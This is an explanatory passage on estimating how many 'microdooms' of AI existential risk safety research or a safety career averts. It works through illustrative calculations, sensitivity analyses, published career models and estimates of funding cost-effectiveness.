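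One researcher adds so little to the total that their work barely changes the value of anyone else's, so they can put all their effort where it does the most good. On the logarithmic curve, this is the deadline with the highest probability times leverage relative to the effort already devoted to it. If leverage is equal and the field puts 10% of its effort into the two-year deadline, 60% into the five-year and 30% into the ten-year, the next researcher does 2.4 times as much good working on the two-year deadline as on the five-year one. Someone who is three times as productive at five-year work would still do more good there.

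Splitting one person's time between all three dates would usually be worse, because that person would learn each subject less well and might finish nothing. The specialist's work may turn out to be useless, but other people are covering the other dates. Ord likewise thinks governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible time frame, but that individuals don't each need to cover them all.

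This division of labour fails if everyone specialises in the same thing. If a thousand people read the same report and switch to work aimed at a two-year deadline, they could leave work for a five-year deadline neglected, even if the first hundred were right to switch. Nobody knows fully who is working on what, so a funder who surveys the field and supports neglected work may do more good than one with a slightly better forecast of the deadline.

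Effort can also be spread too thinly when each technique needs a minimum amount of work. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and three techniques, each of which needs 60 researchers to finish it in time. Dividing the researchers equally would finish none of the techniques in time, while concentrating them on one would finish that one.

Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it assumes that the crucial events will come after 2027, or if it assumes they will come in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. This test suits a field or a government better than a single project. A training method that takes five years fails the first part, and a scheme for containing one company's current models may fail the second, but a field that pursues both can pass.

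## A full calculation from months to risk, and published estimates

If a team adds as much research on one safety technique this year as the whole field now does in a month, the risk falls so little that people measure the change in *microdooms*. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A hundred microdooms are 0.01 percentage points.

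The table follows that month through every step. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Step | Input | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra research today | 1 month | 1 month |
| Share left after the field grows | 0.5 | 15 days |
| Chance that this technique sets the date of the whole plan | 0.3 | 4.5 days on average |
| Gain in timeliness per month at the deadline | 0.89 percentage points | 0.13 percentage points |
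| Risk removed by timely use | 10 percentage points | 134 microdooms |
| Chance that developers adopt the technique | 0.6 | 80 microdooms |

The 0.89 applies to a plan that will be two years late on average, with a spread of three years. The 0.6 is the chance that developers adopt the technique at all. The deadline already allows for the time they need to adopt it, so lowering the 0.6 to reflect slow adoption would count that delay twice.

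If the field has 350 researchers of equal output, a month of its work is about 29 person-years, and each person-year averts 2.7 microdooms. That figure assumes all 350 work on this technique. If only 105 of them do, a month of progress on it takes less than nine person-years, and each averts 9.2 microdooms. An estimate that multiplies by the chance that one technique sets the date should therefore divide by the number of people working on that technique, not by the number in the whole field.

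### Which input matters most

Doubling any of these inputs doubles the answer, so the most important input is the one with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values. The ranges below are judgements, based where possible on cases worked out earlier. For example, the low timeliness figure comes from Plan A's ten extra years, and the high one comes from the lower end of the November forecasts for 2027.

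| Input varied | Low | High | Result (microdooms) | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption | 0.2 | 0.9 | 27 to 120 | 4.5 |
| Share left after growth | 0.12 | 1 | 19 to 160 | 8 |
| Chance of setting the date | 0.05 | 0.9 | 13 to 240 | 18 |
| Timeliness per month (percentage points) | 0.03 | 2.5 | 2.7 to 225 | 83 |
| Risk removed (percentage points) | 0.25 | 30 | 2 to 240 | 120 |

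The amount of risk a technique removes matters most, closely followed by timeliness. A technique might remove only 0.25 points if, for example, it is a third safeguard with the same weaknesses as two already in use. Better data on the field's growth would help much less, although growth is the easiest of the five inputs to measure.

The starting figure of 80 is also more optimistic than it looks. If the inputs are independent and every doubling within each range is equally likely, the median result is 2.3 microdooms, the average is about 20, and only about one result in twenty is above 80. All five inputs in the first table are on the optimistic side. Each is less than four times the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, but together they make the result 34 times the median.

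### Inputs that move together

Multiplying averages is only safe if the inputs are independent, and several of these aren't. The share of the month left after growth and the gain in timeliness both depend on when the deadline falls. Suppose an early and a late deadline are equally likely, and that 0.8 of the month is left if the deadline is early and 0.2 if it is late. For a technique that is nearly finished, a month might add 1.68 points of timeliness with the early deadline and 0.10 with the late one. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.89, but the correct answer is 123 microdooms, because more of the month is left in the case where a month adds more timeliness. For a technique that needs many more years, the two timeliness figures might be reversed, which would lower the answer to 37 microdooms.

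Adoption and risk removed may be negatively correlated, because a careful developer is more likely to adopt a technique but its systems were probably less dangerous to begin with. Assume the developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If careful developers adopt the technique 90% of the time and it removes 4 points of risk, while careless ones adopt it 30% of the time and it would remove 16, the average adoption rate is again 0.6 and the average risk removed is again 10 points. The result is 56 microdooms.

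The chance of setting the date also depends on the deadline, so it has to be estimated from the futures in which the plan narrowly misses that deadline.

### The microdoom models of 2023

Three simple models posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 estimate how much risk one more AI safety career averts. They made the microdoom a familiar unit. Their author called them extremely naive and assumed that the existential risk from AI is above 20%.

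The first has diminishing returns. It starts from a workforce of 350 and supposes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, with the reduction growing as the logarithm of the workforce *n*. This curve reproduces the published result almost exactly:

$$\text{reduction} = 20 \times \frac{\ln n}{\ln 100{,}000}, \qquad \text{gain from one more person} \approx \frac{20}{n \ln 100{,}000}$$

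For 350 people, the gain is just under 0.005 percentage points, and the post gives 49 microdooms per additional career.

The second model assumes that the existing 350 people lower the risk by 10 percentage points and that their impact follows a Pareto distribution, with a tenth of them accounting for 90% of the effect. The median person then averts 31 microdooms, and someone at the 90th percentile averts 269. The mean is higher still, at 286, because a few people at the top avert thousands each.

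That mean of 286 microdooms is 10 percentage points divided by 350 people, so it describes the average person already in the field, not the effect of adding one. On the first model's curve, the existing workforce also averts about 10 points, but the next person adds only a sixth of the average, so using 286 as the value of joining would overstate it sixfold. In a third model, risk falls linearly by a total of 10 points as the field grows from 350 people to 10,000, which gives 10 microdooms per career.

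None of the three models includes a date. Risk depends on how many people work in the field, so someone who joins a month before the deadline counts as much as someone who joins twenty years before. The lack of dates also makes the results hard to compare with the 2.7 microdooms per person-year above. The estimate of 49 microdooms works out to 2.7 a year if a career lasts 18 years, but about 16 a year if advanced AI ends the career after three. And because every extra person lowers the risk, the models can't represent a technique that arrives too late to help.

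Some readers' objections concern this gap. One pointed out that research loses value if someone else would have done it later, and that most papers have little influence, which usually fades soon after publication. Another expected the field to keep growing, which would shrink one person's share.

A third objection is that microdooms measure changes in total risk, so the number a project averts depends on how dangerous later periods are. Suppose some work cuts the risk in this decade from 20% to 18%. If no other decade is dangerous, it averts 20,000 microdooms. If nine more decades at 20% follow, humanity has only a 13% chance of surviving all nine, and the same work averts about 2,700. People can use microdooms to compare projects without agreeing on how valuable the distant future is, but they still have to agree on how long the danger lasts.

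The field is also larger now. With the headcount used earlier, which comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), and everything else unchanged, the results in microdooms are:

| Size of field | Month-to-risk calculation, per person-year | Diminishing returns, per career | Pareto mean, per career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 2.7 | 49 | 286 |
| 600 (technical staff) | 1.6 | 29 | 167 |
| 1,100 (all staff) | 0.9 | 16 | 91 |

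One commenter noticed that revisions to past years' counts had all been upwards and suggested that the present technical count was 50–100% too low. If the true number is 1,200, the figures in the middle row halve. The non-technical count may be too high, as someone at a centre listed with 25 staff commented on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, guessing that about a quarter of them do relevant work.

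### A career estimate from 2026

A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania estimated the value of a safety career in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), using assumptions meant to be sceptical. The student assumed that each doubling of all the safety research ever done lowers the risk of AI catastrophe by 5% of its previous level. The student would graduate in 2029 and work for 3.6 years until AGI arrives, producing the equivalent of 1.7 years of an average researcher's work, out of about 15,000 for the whole field. The calculation also assumes a 30% chance that nobody equally good would otherwise have taken the job.

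With a 0.75% probability of catastrophe, these inputs imply about 0.02 microdooms for the whole career. The student had mistakenly attributed the 0.75% to the forecasting group Samotsvety, and one of its members pointed out that the group's actual estimate was 25%. Using 25% raises the result to about 0.6 microdooms. The student could no longer say where the 0.75% came from, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of sceptical assumptions.

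That is still only one-eightieth of the 49 in the 2023 model, although the two nearly agree on how much risk a doubling of research removes, with 1.25 percentage points in the corrected estimate and 1.2 in the 2023 model. The 30% chance of being irreplaceable explains a factor of 3.3 of the gap. Nearly all the rest, a factor of about 25, arises because the 2023 model adds one person to 350, while the 2026 estimate adds 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000. The second comparison is better if research accumulates towards a deadline, because a newcomer's few years should then be compared with everything the field produces by that date.

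Both estimates assume that safety research can't make matters worse. One commenter on the 2026 post thought that much past safety work had done harm by making AI easier to sell, and advised people not to start a safety career unless they can explain how they would avoid that. Another cited a Rethink Priorities model in which a small AI project, if it has any effect, has a 30% chance of a bad one. If good and bad effects are equally large, the project's expected value is 40% (70% minus 30%) of what it would be if it could only help, which reduces the 80 microdooms to 32.

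### Dollars per microdoom

Funders publish few numbers of this kind. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) asked for an AI safety equivalent of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that estimates what it costs to save a life. Dickens answered that none exists because anyone estimating cost-effectiveness in AI safety has to invent the most uncertain inputs, and other people's inputs would give radically different results. He still thinks people should make more of these estimates. Someone at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, said it uses cost-effectiveness estimates. Austin Chen of Manifund suspected that large funders have little reason to publish theirs, since they get their money either way and publication exposes them to criticism.

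In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere (2026) published rough estimates he had made a few years earlier. He guessed that the AI safety community had lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. He also guessed that this had taken 300 to 10,000 people an average of 3 to 7 years each, at a cost of $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year. That gives $18,000 to $12.5 million per microdoom, with a median of $267,000.

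*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* starts from an old 80,000 Hours estimate that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%, and assumes 30 years of spending and a total risk of 10%. Averting a microdoom costs $3 million if the 1% is a share of that risk, but $300,000 if it is a full percentage point. The original wording could mean either.

Impact List, a newer source, is a website that ranks 73 wealthy donors by the estimated effect of their gifts. A commenter put its default cost for AI safety at $1.2 million per microdoom. According to *Introducing Impact List*, language models did most of the research behind the site's estimates, and the site doesn't distinguish the average effect of past money from the effect of the next dollar, or account for one donor's money displacing another's.

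If each of the 600 researchers costs $150,000 a year, the illustrative calculation gives about $94,000 per microdoom. This is well below Sempere's median, as expected when all the inputs lean optimistic. The figure also excludes the cost of computing power and of the organisations supporting the researchers.

These estimates of what a microdoom costs are separate from what it is worth and what a funder should be willing to pay. The 2023 post valued one at $40 million, since a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people is 8,000 lives in expectation, and charities can save a life for about $5,000. The economist Charles Jones starts from the $10 million that US regulators generally use as the value of a life (Stanford GSB, 2026). At that value, a microdoom is worth $10 to each American, or about $3.4 billion in total. At either valuation, almost any safety work looks worth funding. Jones's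 paper, *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, finds exceptions mainly where the risk is low and the available ways of reducing it are ineffective.

Sempere argues that a donor with a limited budget shouldn't use these values as a price limit. Good headphones may be worth thousands of dollars to him, but he won't pay that while excellent ones cost less than $500. To set a limit, he divides the money available for reducing existential risk, $3 billion to $15 billion at the time, by the risk left to remove, and gets about $54,000 per microdoom. Funders should eagerly fund anything cheaper. Other people's limits are much higher, with a median of about $4.6 million in the collection used by *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*. Sempere's limit should rise as the available money grows.

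### What the number is good for

Breaking an estimate into inputs is most useful for finding out which disagreements matter. When comparing the two career estimates, for example, people who argued about how much each doubling of research helps would have missed the factor of 25.

Rethink Priorities, which compares charitable causes, found something similar in the model behind a fund it launched in 2026. The model lowers the value of all work outside AI by 40%, because AI may make that work irrelevant. Staff arrived at that figure by informally asking several people. A reader challenged it, but raising it to 90% moved little extra money to AI, because diminishing returns and attitudes to risk also shape the allocation. The weight on effects more than 500 years away can matter far more, because any value clearly above zero makes the scores of funds that work on catastrophic risks enormous.

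Nobody has measured the decisive input, which is how many points of catastrophe risk a safety technique removes, and nobody can rerun history with and without the technique to find out. In the discussion started by Trazzi, Neel Nanda, a safety researcher, suggested estimating what an extra million dollars would do under stated assumptions, so that people who share those assumptions could use the result. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Coefficient Giving when it was called Open Philanthropy, added that such estimates go out of date quickly because research topics come in and out of fashion within a few years.

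Ranking projects is easier when they share inputs. If two teams work on the same technique, its value and its chance of adoption are the same for both, so errors in those inputs cancel out. In the 2026 career estimate, the threshold for acting on a comparison is that one option looks at least five times better. Using the ranges in the sensitivity table, if two teams differ only in how much of their lead survives the field's growth, the one that looks five times better is actually better about 97% of the time. For two unrelated techniques with independent errors in every input, that falls to about 70%, and one project would have to look about 50 times better to give 90% confidence that it is better.
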